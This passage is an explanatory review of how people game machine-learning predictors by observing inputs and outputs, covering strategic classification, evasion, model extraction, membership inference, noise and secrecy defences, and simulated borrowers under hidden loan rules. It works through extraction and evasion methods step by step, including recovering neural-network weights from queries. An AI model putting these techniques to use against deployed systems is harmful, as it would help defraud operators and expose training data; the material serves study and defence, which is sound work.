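# Protecting machine-learning predictors from people who game them by observing inputs and outputs

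## How seeing a predictor's inputs and outputs lets people game it

In machine learning, a predictor is a trained model that maps an input, such as a loan application, to an output, such as a score or a decision. Banks use predictors to rank borrowers, email providers use them to catch spam, and employers use them to screen job applicants. The people who submit the inputs usually prefer one output to another. If they learn which inputs lead to which outputs, they can often get the output they prefer without seeing the model's code or parameters.

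Two research fields study the problem. Adversarial machine learning grew out of computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates some of the field's early results to 2004, when researchers showed that small changes to a message could fool linear spam filters. Strategic classification draws on economics and learning theory and mostly concerns people who apply for something. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out its basic model, a game in which one player publishes a decision rule and the other changes their input in response.

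### A loan score

An imaginary lender scores each application on three features, which are properties of the input that the predictor uses. The score starts at 400 points. It gains 2 points for every $1,000 of yearly income and 10 points for every year at the current address. It loses 3 points for every percentage point of credit utilisation, which is the share of the card limit that the applicant has used. The lender approves anyone who scores at or above the threshold of 420.

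An applicant earns $50,000, has lived at her address for four years and owes $6,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, so her utilisation is 60%. Her score is 400 + 100 + 40 − 180 = 360, and the lender turns her down. She could make up the missing 60 points with another $30,000 of income, six more years at the same address, or a fall in utilisation to 40%. Any of these would bring her to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes. Here the boundary is a flat surface, and one line of algebra describes it. In a large neural network it bends in ways that nobody can write down, but the applicant still has to find a point on the far side that she can easily reach.

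Utilisation is by far the easiest of the three to change. She can borrow $2,000 from her brother, pay it onto the card, apply for the loan and repay him afterwards. Her total debt is unchanged, but she now scores 420. To do this, she has to know that utilisation counts and roughly how much.

### What an observer can see

Most applicants see only their own result. An applicant who is refused learns that she is on the wrong side of the boundary, but has to guess which figure to change. If the lender also returns the score, she knows how far off she is. She can apply again, but each attempt takes time, and unless she lies, she can submit only her true figures.

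People can learn more about a predictor by seeing other people's inputs and results as well as their own. A broker who has filed two hundred applications can look for the pattern that separates approvals from refusals, and so can members of a forum who post their figures and outcomes. But the broker cannot choose the inputs. If his clients with high incomes also tend to have low credit utilisation, he cannot tell which of the two got them approved, and he may advise the next client to change the wrong thing. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants in this situation. They respond to an estimate of the rule, so the firm that hid it cannot fully predict what they will do.

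An observer who can choose inputs freely can work out a simple scoring formula by changing one input at a time. Suppose the lender runs an online calculator that returns a score for any set of figures. Each submission is a query, and anyone who can send queries and see outputs without seeing the parameters has black-box access. The observer enters the applicant's figures and gets 360. He adds $1,000 of income and gets 362, so the formula gives two points per $1,000 of income. Two more queries, each changing one other figure, give him the rest of the formula. Real predictors take many more than four queries, and even more when the output is only yes or no. But Vassilev and colleagues rate black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because they use interfaces that the operator provides for normal use.

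*Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), a white paper by privacy lawyers and data scientists, points out that security teams used to guard the point of access to a database or network. This works badly against people who manipulate a model, because they may not need access to its source code. They often do need its output, so the paper counts limits on output among the simplest and most effective protections.

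### What an observer can learn

The applicant wants only an input that gets her the loan. Security researchers call it evasion when someone crafts an input so that a predictor misclassifies it at the time of use. An observer with black-box access can search for such an input directly by changing a submission little by little and watching the output. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

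An observer can also use the same answers to recover the predictor's parameters, or just its behaviour, which is called model extraction. The four calculator queries recovered the model completely. With a more complicated predictor, the observer typically trains a copy, called a substitute model, on the predictor's answers. The copy need not be exact. A loan applicant, for example, only needs it to be right near the part of the boundary she could plausibly reach.

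Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often "not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". In the loan case, a broker with a copy of the lender's model can try ten thousand variations of a client's application on his own computer, and none of them will appear in the lender's logs. He can also look inside the copy and calculate which change raises the score fastest, while an outsider with only the calculator has to use trial and error. He can reuse the copy for every client. This works only if inputs that succeed on the copy also succeed on the original, a property called transfer. They often do, and several of the studies that Vassilev and colleagues review attribute this to different models learning decision boundaries that partly coincide.

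Outputs can also reveal facts about the training data. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to judge whether a given record was in that data. It works because training reduces the model's error on the records it learns from, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the record was among them. A positive result might reveal that someone once borrowed from a lender, and for a model trained on patients with a rare disease, it reveals a diagnosis. Membership inference doesn't help an applicant get a loan, but it exploits the same outputs, so a lender who returns less information to frustrate brokers may protect past borrowers as well. *Input Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, covers a separate leak, in which attackers try to reconstruct what other users submitted to a trained model from the outputs those users received.

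### Proxies, gaming and improvement

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. Nobody can measure that when she applies, so the predictor uses proxies, features that correlated with repayment among past borrowers. Hardt and colleagues give the example of school admissions. The number of books in the parents' household correlates strongly with a pupil's success, but if an admissions office started to count books, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. This happens because the original correlation held among people who had no reason to fake the proxy.

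Gaming means changing an input to get a better output without changing the quality that the output is meant to measure. (Some texts call this "gamification", though it has nothing to do with points and badges.) The brother's $2,000 is an example of gaming. If the applicant had instead paid off $2,000 from her wages over a year, the feature would have moved by the same amount, but the change would count as improvement because she would owe less and would probably be a safer borrower.

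*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement in causal terms. Gaming changes only the prediction, while improvement also changes the true quality being predicted. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly on open-source contributions. An applicant who pads her contributions becomes a better engineer if contributing builds skill, but not if skill is simply what leads people to contribute. The company cannot tell from applications alone which is the case, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal structure.

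A rule built on non-causal features can still lead people to improve rather than game it. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the rule uses only a symptom of quality, but people improve anyway because changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. For instance, a credit applicant with no relative to help her may find that spending less is the easiest way to lower her utilisation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies classifiers that prompt both strategic changes and genuine improvement, whereas the classical models counted every response as manipulation. Allowing some gaming may also be useful. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who does not know which features matter and finds out by observing what happens when people change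 them.

As Miller and colleagues concede, "gaming" tends to mean whatever behavior the system's operator dislikes, and an applicant may have a legitimate claim to some control over a rule used to make decisions about her.

### Applicants and attackers

An applicant who games a lender wants a loan, not the lender's failure. If she would repay it, both sides gain when she gets it. Hardt and colleagues reject zero-sum models for this reason, noting that when a good student gets into a good college, both succeed. By contrast, when someone gets malware past a detector, he gains and the operator loses.

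In strategic classification, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the value of the outcome and c is the cost of the change. This choice is called her best response. If a loan is worth $500 more to an applicant than her next best offer, she will make a change that costs $50 but not one that costs $600. A lender can therefore discourage gaming by making it expensive, even if it remains possible.

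Much of adversarial machine learning ignores the money or effort each change takes and instead limits how far the input can move. The attacker may pick any input within a distance ε of the original, and the analyst assumes he finds the worst one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, favour this worst-case analysis partly because it also covers rare accidents that random testing would miss. But it can describe people's behaviour badly. They also note that the much-discussed attacker who makes a self-driving car misread road signs may have little financial motive. A defence that fails against the worst case may still be good enough against applicants who have to spend money or effort on every change, but somebody has to show that it is.

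### Secrecy and the adaptive attacker

The lender may first want to keep the formula secret. This is security through obscurity, which works only while the other side does not know how the system works. Cryptographers distrust it and follow Kerckhoffs' principle, under which the designer assumes that the opponent knows the whole mechanism apart from a small key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and allow a defender to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it through queries. Fresh random noise on each answer meets both conditions, but a fixed offset added to every score does not, because anyone who knows what a score should have been can find the offset by subtraction.

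Four queries to the calculator were enough to recover the loan formula, and the lender cannot simply replace it as it would a password, because the weights reflect how borrowers actually behave. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" on similar grounds, though theoretical results differ on whether it reduces gaming in practice. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of ten years of adversarial machine learning, describes a related failure in neural networks. Some defences hide the gradient, the information about which small change to an input would change the output most. Attackers got around these defences by training a substitute model and using its gradient instead.

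Those attackers were adaptive, meaning they knew which defence was in place and adjusted to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires, as part of its definition, that the attacker build an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence but may still have only black-box access to the model.

Suppose the lender starts rounding scores to the nearest 50. The observer repeats his old queries, adding $1,000 of income, and sees 350 both times. A lender who tested only against those queries would conclude that rounding works. But an observer who has heard about the rounding can add $100,000 instead, see the score jump from 350 to 550, and work out the weight on income again. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) describes a defence that fails against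 adaptive attacks as essentially security by obscurity, since it depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

Published defences can also fail against attackers who adapt to them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although nearly all of the original evaluations had included attacks meant to be adaptive. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests defences against membership inference, in this case attempts to learn what was in the training data of a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model. It measures the attacks by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect attack. Removing selected tokens held a naive attacker to 0.548, close to guessing, but attackers who allowed for the removal reached 0.653, and 0.694 when they measured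 the fragmentation it had left behind.

### Four kinds of evidence

Theory, laboratory experiments, field studies and incident reports all provide evidence on how far people can game predictors and what stops them, but they partly disagree on whether secrecy helps. Some of the disagreement arises because each can reveal different things. A theorem holds for every predictor that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions can be demanding. In the basic model of Hardt and colleagues, the applicant knows the published rule exactly, and both sides know how much money or effort each change of input takes.

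In a laboratory, researchers own the predictor, so they can count queries and check every answer against the truth. Experiments are therefore the best source on how well an attack or a defence works under stated conditions, but they provide less evidence about whether those conditions occur outside the laboratory. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) complains that reviewers now expect a defence to be almost perfect while holding attacks to a more relaxed standard. A high success rate for an attack therefore deserves some of the suspicion that new defences routinely get.

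Field studies follow real borrowers or claimants, who bear real costs and often misunderstand the rule. Only these studies can show how much gaming takes place when money is at stake. They are weaker at establishing cause, because a fall in credit utilisation looks the same in the data whether a borrower paid down the debt with wages or with money from a brother. Incident reports establish that somebody attacked a product in use, and how. The methods can be cruder than laboratory work suggests. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, people got past a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking or blurring images. No one can calculate a rate of attacks from such reports, because they leave out the attacks that nobody noticed.

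## Theory: how many queries it takes to learn or mislead a predictor

Four queries were enough to recover the imaginary lender's whole formula because it was a weighted sum and the calculator returned the exact score. Most predictors return something less convenient, such as a probability or a bare yes or no, and some have millions of parameters. Theorists study how the number of queries grows with the size of the predictor, mainly whether it is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. If the number of queries grows as the square of the number of features, 100 features take about 10,000 queries, which anyone could send with a short script. If each extra feature doubled the number instead, 100 features would take about 10³⁰ queries, more than anyone could ever send.

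### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, one of the most popular models for yes-or-no predictions, starts out like the loan score. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results with a constant, the intercept β. It then squeezes the total t into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The squeezing hides the sum from a casual reader, but anyone can undo it. Rearranging gives (1 − p)/p = e^(−t), and taking logarithms gives

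ln(p/(1 − p)) = t = w·x + β.

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which an observer can compute from the returned probability. The right-hand side is linear in the input x, so each query supplies one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the intercept. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them.

Suppose a lender's model has two features and the observer sends three queries.

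| Input | Returned probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 |

At (0, 0) the log-odds equal the intercept, which is therefore −1. Setting the first feature to 1 raises the log-odds by 1, and setting the second to 1 lowers them by 1, so the weights are 1 and −1. The observer can then calculate the probability for any other input. At (3, 1), for instance, the log-odds are −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 and the probability is 0.731. If the lender approves at 0.5 or above, the decision boundary is the line on which the first feature exceeds the second by 1. The choice of inputs matters, because the observer would have learned nothing about the second feature from (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0).

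In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained yes-or-no models of this kind on public data and recovered them with 41 queries on average. They also showed that the method works on commercial services. The number of queries depends on how many features the model has, not on how much data it was trained on, so a lender gets no extra protection from learning the weights from ten million loans instead of ten thousand.

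### When only the decision comes back

If the lender returns only an approval or a refusal, the observer has no equation to solve, but he can still find the boundary by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the midpoint of the interval that must contain it. The applicant from the loan example is refused at 60% utilisation and would be approved at 0%, so the boundary lies between the two. The observer tries 30% and is approved, so the boundary is between 30% and 60%. He then tries 45% and is refused, which narrows the interval to 30% to 45%. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about 0.06 percentage points. Another ten would narrow it to less than a millionth of the original range.

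He can then compare features. Starting from the boundary at 40% utilisation, he adds $30,000 of income and bisects again to find how far utilisation can rise before the lender refuses. It can rise by 20 percentage points, so $1,000 of income offsets two-thirds of a point of utilisation. Doubling every number in the formula, including the threshold, changes no decisions, so he cannot learn from decisions alone that the weights are 2 and 3 rather than 4 and 6, and the difference does not affect his client.

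### The cheapest input that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, formalized the search for an affordable change that works, with a spammer in place of the applicant. The spammer's ideal message is the one that sells best, and each departure from it costs him sales. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. He can submit any message he likes, but sees only the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek ask whether he can find the lowest-cost message that gets through, or one whose cost is within a stated factor of the lowest, using only polynomially many queries.

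For linear classifiers whose features can take any value, he can get as close to the lowest cost as he likes. He first changes the blocked message into the accepted one, a feature at a time, until the decision flips. The feature he has just changed must carry some weight. He bisects along it to get very close to the boundary, then searches along each of the other features to find out how much it weighs by comparison. Because both the score and the cost are simple sums, the cheapest plan is to change a single feature, the one that moves the score most per unit of cost. (The woman with the helpful brother did exactly this when she lowered her utilisation and left everything else alone.)

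Features that are either present or absent, such as words in an email, make the problem much harder. A word with a very small weight affects the decision only if the other words can bring the score almost exactly to the threshold. Lowd and Meek prove that finding out whether they can is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The spammer can still find a good message without solving this problem. He starts from an accepted message and repeatedly removes one of its differences from his ideal message, or replaces two differences with one, keeping each change only if the message still gets through. If all differences count equally, he ends up with at most twice the minimum number.

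Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters that they trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer did better than the theorem guarantees. In more than half of the successful runs, the message's cost was within 17% of the minimum, and in the worst run it was 50% above the minimum. But with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the spammer typically needed 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against the other, and the worst case took almost 6.5 million. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced the typical figures to 10,000 and 25,000. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expected that someone who knew about spam could use far fewer queries.

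These guarantees do not extend to every classifier. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts only two combinations of features. A spammer who has been given the one that serves him worse can find the other only by luck or by trying exponentially many combinations. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers a much more plausible family, in which the inputs on one side of the boundary form a convex set, so that a straight line between any two of them never leaves it. It gives algorithms that find a nearly optimal input for the attacker with polynomially many queries, even though efficient reverse engineering of these classifiers is generally impossible. Applicants may therefore be able to get around a lender's boundary easily even when it is too complicated to copy.

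*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a theorem by Vorobeychik and Li that an adversary can efficiently reverse engineer any efficiently learnable classifier. This adds to the defender's difficulty, because the defender has to learn the classifier from data. Vorobeychik and Li also considered defenders who randomise their answers, and found that the adversary's success then depends on how the defender randomises.

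### What noise costs the observer

Suppose the lender with the two-feature model adds fresh random noise to every probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The observer can send the same input n times and average the answers. If the noise is independent each time and has no bias, the variances add, so the sum of n answers has variance n × 0.1². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance 0.1²/n and a typical error of 0.1/√n. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes n = (0.1/0.01)² = 100 queries per input. The observer therefore needs 300 queries instead of three, and halving the error again would take 1,200.

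The observer may want that extra precision, because converting probabilities back to log-odds magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 becomes about 0.04 in the log-odds near a probability of 0.5, and almost 0.1 near 0.119. The noise only multiplies the number of queries the attack needs, while every honest applicant who asks once gets an answer that is typically off by 0.1. Repeated queries also overcome random reversals of decisions if the lender draws fresh randomness each time. If the lender flips one decision in ten, an observer who asks five times and takes the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

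The lender can prevent this by calculating the noise from the input itself with a secret key, so that identical applications always get identical noise. An observer who submits (0, 0) a hundred times then gets the same wrong number every time, and averaging doesn't help him. This gives much less protection against someone who knows what kind of formula he is looking for. He can send several hundred different applications, each with its own error, and fit the logistic formula to all the answers at once, which averages the errors out.

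### Recovering a neural network

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of what it receives, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. The most common such function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network therefore divides its possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the output changes at a constant rate, and at the boundaries the rate jumps because a neuron has switched on or off. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) use these jumps to recover the weights.

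A network with one neuron and output 5 × max(2x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0) shows the principle. The observer moves along a line through the input space, compares slopes at different points, and bisects the interval between points whose slopes differ until he finds a kink at (1, 1). The output is constant on one side of the kink, and on the other it rises by 10 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 5 for each unit of x₂. These changes in slope, 10 and −5, are in the same ratio as the neuron's weights, 2 and −1. The expression inside the max must be zero at the kink, so with those weights the constant must be −1. The factor of 5 does not prevent the observer from recovering the neuron, because he can assign it to the next layer.

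In a larger network, the attacker does this for every neuron in the first layer, then calculates what that layer does and "peels it off" to attack the next. He cannot tell in advance which layer a kink belongs to. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give matching weights, while kinks from deeper layers give inconsistent ones, so he keeps the weights that recur. Small errors are a more serious problem because they can grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues note that an error of one in a million in the first layer can become one in ten thousand in the second, which may ruin the third, so they repeatedly refine each layer before going on. They recovered a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, in about 3 million queries and less than an hour. On every input, the copy's output was within about 0.00000003 of the original's.

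One step of Carlini and colleagues' method took a lot of computation. A neuron that computes max(z, 0) and one that computes max(−z, 0) bend at the same place and by the same amount. They differ only by a straight-line term, which other neurons could also have supplied, so an attacker cannot tell the sign of the weights from the bend. In the general case, the method had to try every combination of signs in a layer. That takes few extra queries, but the computing time doubles with each neuron, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

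*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find the signs one neuron at a time. The method nudges the input in a direction that changes one neuron's total much more than the others', then nudges it the opposite way. The neuron passes the change on to the output only when its total goes positive, so the nudge that moves the output more usually reveals the sign. Evidence from 200 inputs settled the sign for most neurons. With separate methods for the first and last hidden layers, all 2,048 signs in an image classifier with 1.2 million weights were found in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. This removed the exponential step, so in theory the whole attack is now polynomial in both queries and time.

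Both results depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any input and receives the full numerical output, computed to 64-bit precision. They consider only one assumption essential, that the network uses ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation function. The attack relies on finding kinks in the network's output, and a network built on smooth functions has none. Even a perfect attack recovers only a network that behaves identically to the original, because queries cannot detect how the neurons are numbered.

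Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the attack to a variant of ReLU and finds that it remains polynomial when the network returns only its top few scores. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claims a polynomial attack that needs only the final decision. A later paper by Ito, Miura and Todo questions whether that attack is polynomial. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require knowing the network's architecture.

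Extraction of deep networks still works far less well in practice than in theory. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) tested extraction with help that no outsider would have, including access to the target's gradients and hidden activations. On the largest artificial network, the extraction recovered no neurons in the deepest ReLU layer. Two reconstructed image classifiers agreed with their originals on only 56% and 58% of predictions.

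### Accurate answers make misleading easier

All of these attacks first try to learn something about the predictor. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, study an attacker who only wants to make it fail. Their predictor uses a fixed secret matrix to compress a list of n numbers into a much shorter list of k numbers, called a sketch. A responder then uses the sketch to estimate the input's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Some neural networks also contain layers that compress their input. Compression discards information, so inputs with different norms can produce the same sketch, and the attacker looks for inputs that exploit this.

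If the attacker fixes all his queries in advance, the number that a randomly chosen sketch can answer grows exponentially with k. He does much better by using earlier answers to choose later queries. Each query combines a signal of known size with random noise. He adds the noise from queries that the responder judged long and subtracts the noise from those it judged short. When the answers are accurate, the total tends to lean towards a hidden direction in which the sketch confuses noise with signal. He then puts more noise in the directions this total suggests and repeats the process until the responder makes many mistakes.

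The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how accurate the answers have to be. Let α be the relative error that counts as a failure. Cohen and Stemmer prove that about k + α²k² queries are enough, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With k = 10,000, a responder that must be accurate to about 1% can fail after on the order of 10,000 queries. If errors of a large fixed percentage are acceptable, the number is on the order of 100 million. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because Cohen and Stemmer did not try to keep the constants small. With probability at least 0.9, the attacker ends up with a batch of queries in which the share of wrong answers can be pushed close to half, the rate expected from random guessing.

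The theorem holds even if the responder has unlimited computing power, knows the attacker's method and changes how it answers after every query. Known defences that randomise their answers already withstand roughly k² queries at constant accuracy, so no other way of answering can do substantially better for a fixed sketch of this kind. Rounding the prediction or adding noise to it afterwards does not avoid the limit, although noise helps up to that point by hiding some of what an accurate answer would reveal. Cohen and Stemmer suggest that a defender could also replace the sketch from time to time, so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date.

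They leave a gap for responders that treat each query separately and do not know how the attacker generates inputs. The best known defence of this type is guaranteed to withstand only about α⁴k² queries. With k = 10,000 and α = 0.1, that is 10,000 queries, while the attack needs about a million, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the true limit. Nor is it known whether equally sharp limits hold for nonlinear compression, as in most of a neural network. The result is very recent, and Cohen and Stemmer disclose that they used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help write and improve the proofs, so independent checking matters more than usual.

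### Account limits and unknown features

A polynomial number of queries can still be too many to send in practice. At one test message a minute, the 119,000 queries that Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed would take 83 days. The email provider might well have retrained the filter by then, and Lowd and Meek leave open whether the old knowledge would still be useful. An operator can also cap the queries from each account or charge for them. *Security Theater* (2018) stresses that reverse engineering depends on how much the attacker can explore, but adds that a straight-line approximation to a curved boundary may be good enough. The approximation's errors matter less to a spammer, who can make up for them by sending more messages, than to someone applying for one mortgage.

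Being able to choose the inputs matters as much as how many there are. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a result by Blum and Rivest that when someone else has picked the inputs, even deciding whether any three-neuron network fits the answers is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, but the broker who sees only his clients' applications is in a similar position, and none of the query counts above apply to him.

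The theorems also mostly assume that the attacker knows the features and can set them freely. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this from indirect queries, in which he submits an input such as a document, and the operator extracts the features by a method he may not know. A lender might also add credit bureau information that never appears on the application form. If an unseen feature of a linear model stays constant throughout the attacker's queries, it only shifts the intercept, and he can still learn the other weights. But the shift may differ between clients, so he will have to find the intercept again for each one.

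## Theory: whether hiding the decision rule reduces gaming

Most applicants cannot send a lender thousands of test applications, so if the lender keeps its rule secret, they have to guess it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* mentions one organised attempt, a German project that asked the public to donate their records so it could reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Theorists have modelled people acting on such guesses and found that secrecy can hurt the firm as well as the applicants.

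### The game with a published rule

In the basic model of strategic classification, from Hardt and colleagues, the firm first commits to a rule f that accepts or refuses each possible input. Each person then makes her best response, given the cost c(x, y) of changing her input from x to y. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and refusal −1, so she gains 2 by turning a refusal into an acceptance. If f already accepts her, she does nothing. Otherwise she finds the accepted input with the lowest cost of change and switches to it if that cost is less than 2.

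Let Δ(x) be the input she ends up with and h(x) the correct decision about her original input. The firm's error is the share of people for whom h(x) ≠ f(Δ(x)). The firm therefore applies its rule to the changed input, although the correct decision depends on the original one. A rule that fits past records very well can thus have a large error. A strategy-robust rule, which is trained to account for how people will respond to it, may look too strict on the same records and still have a lower error.

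How hard it is to find the best rule depends on what it costs people to change their inputs. In the simplest case, each input has a price, and a person pays the difference between the old input's price and the new one's, as parents would if they went from 50 books to 100. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a rule as close to the best possible as desired. It works even if the correct decisions are too complicated to learn efficiently, because people's changes to their inputs smooth out the complications. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. Hardt and colleagues hoped that published rules could sometimes perform as well as secret ones, but accepted that analysis might show secrecy to be necessary in other cases.

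### A bar at 70

Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those who score 60 or more are qualified, meaning they would repay. To get a loan, any applicant can and will raise her score by up to 10 points without becoming a better borrower. If the lender published a cutoff of 60, everyone who started at 50 or more would get a loan. It therefore publishes a cutoff of 70, which only applicants who started at 60 or more can reach, so all the qualified applicants get loans and no one else does.

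Now the lender hides the bar, and people guess that it is 67. Applicants between 60 and 67 raise their scores to 67 and stop there, while applicants between 67 and 70 believe they already pass and do nothing. Because the guess is 3 points too low, the lender wrongly rejects everyone in this 10-point band, which contains a quarter of the qualified applicants. People between 57 and 60 also raise their scores to 67 and gain nothing, although the lender is right to reject them.

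A more accurate guess would not necessarily help. If people guess that the cutoff is 69.9, the lender still refuses everyone between 60 and 70, most of them by a tenth of a point.

Guessing too high does less damage, because a 3-point overestimate misclassifies only the applicants in a 3-point band. If people guess that the cutoff is 73, those between 63 and 73 raise their scores to 73 and pass, although those who started at 70 or above didn't need to. Applicants between 60 and 63 think they can't reach 73 and don't raise their scores, so the lender wrongly refuses them.

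### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* generalizes this comparison. The firm uses a rule f, and people respond to their estimate of it, f̂. The price of opacity is the firm's error when people respond to f̂ minus its error when they respond to f. In the loan example, the published rule makes no errors, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points when people guess 67 and 3 when they guess 73. When the price of opacity is positive, the firm would have a lower error if it published the rule.

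The paper also explains why a small misjudgment can do so much damage. If applicants guess that the threshold is 67, the true and guessed rules disagree only about scores between 67 and 70, and only 3% of applicants start there. But people who change their scores go no further than they think they must, so they gather at or just above 67, where the two rules disagree. The *enlargement set* contains everyone whose final decision changes because they responded to the estimate instead of the real rule. In this example, it contains everyone who starts with a score between 60 and 70. The paper proves that everyone in the enlargement set would pass under a published rule but fails under the hidden one.

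But some of those people may deserve to fail, so hiding the rule does not always increase the lender's error. The paper proves that it does whenever the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the published rule misclassifies. Suppose the published rule gets 4% of applicants wrong, and hiding it changes the decision for 10%. Hiding it can correct at most the original 4%, so at least 6% of applicants are newly misclassified, and the lender's error rises by at least 2 percentage points.

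Hiding the rule can also reduce error. Suppose the lender mistakenly sets its bar at 65. If it publishes the bar, everyone from 55 upwards passes, including some who should not, who make up 5% of all applicants. If it hides the bar and people guess 68, those between 55 and 58 give up, and the error falls to 2%. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* includes a simulation in which hiding the rule keeps error well below the level under a published rule, however many examples people learn from. The paper also notes that a firm that hides its rule and ignores the effects of secrecy can sometimes do better than it would with the best possible published rule.

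In the paper's theoretical examples, hiding the rule adds more error when many people are close to the boundary. For one family of bell-shaped populations, the added error can come arbitrarily close to 1, meaning that a rule that is nearly perfect when published would almost always be wrong when hidden. In a simulation with a standard bell curve, the added error was about 0.5 when each person had seen only a few other people's results. It fell to about 0.3 once they had seen roughly 100 and then stopped falling, although their estimates of the rule were already very accurate by about 30. This is probably because people whose estimate is even slightly too low still end up just short of the boundary, as with the guess of 69.9.

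### Borrowers who learn from their friends

For a more realistic test, *Strategic Classification in the Dark* used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site. The researchers trained a strategy-robust rule on six features that borrowers can influence, including card utilisation and the number of credit inquiries. They then simulated how each borrower would respond after seeing the features and results of a sample of other people.

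When the simulated borrowers knew the lender's rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on people who did not game at all. When they had to infer the rule from a few examples, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, no better than if nobody had changed anything. This was because the lender had made the rule stricter to allow for gaming, but most borrowers failed to make the right changes. Accuracy was still about 4 points lower when each borrower had seen 4,096 examples. By then most borrowers were changing the right things, but many did not change them enough to reach the decision boundary.

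Qualified borrowers with little information did worst. Among those who saw the fewest examples, roughly half were refused under the hidden rule but would have been approved under a published one. The researchers also used Prosper's social network to let each borrower learn from friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have been approved on her true figures, but the lender had refused all but one of the people she could observe, so she misjudged the rule, changed her figures and was refused. Another could have been approved after a change that took little effort, but she had few connections and thought it would take too much.

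These percentages are based on real borrowers' figures, but the changes borrowers made to those figures were simulated. The researchers counted borrowers as qualified if Prosper had given them a credit grade of B or better, so the experiment measured agreement with Prosper's own forecasts rather than whether borrowers repaid.

### Applicants who respond to last year's rule

A lender or university deals with applicants over time, so it can correct its rule as it goes, while applicants look at what it did before. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time. Each can change her features only to certain other values. The decision-maker sees the features she presents, decides, and then learns whether she was qualified.

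If the firm publishes its current rule, the number of mistakes it can be forced to make is at most proportional to k_out × d. Here k_out is the largest number of different inputs that one applicant can reach. The quantity d measures how complicated the set of candidate rules is, and equals the number of mistakes that an adversary could force on the best learner if nobody gamed. Now suppose that the firm hides the current rule and applicants respond to an average of earlier ones, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the next newer one. Shao and colleagues prove an upper limit proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

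k_in × k_out × d / (1 − γ),

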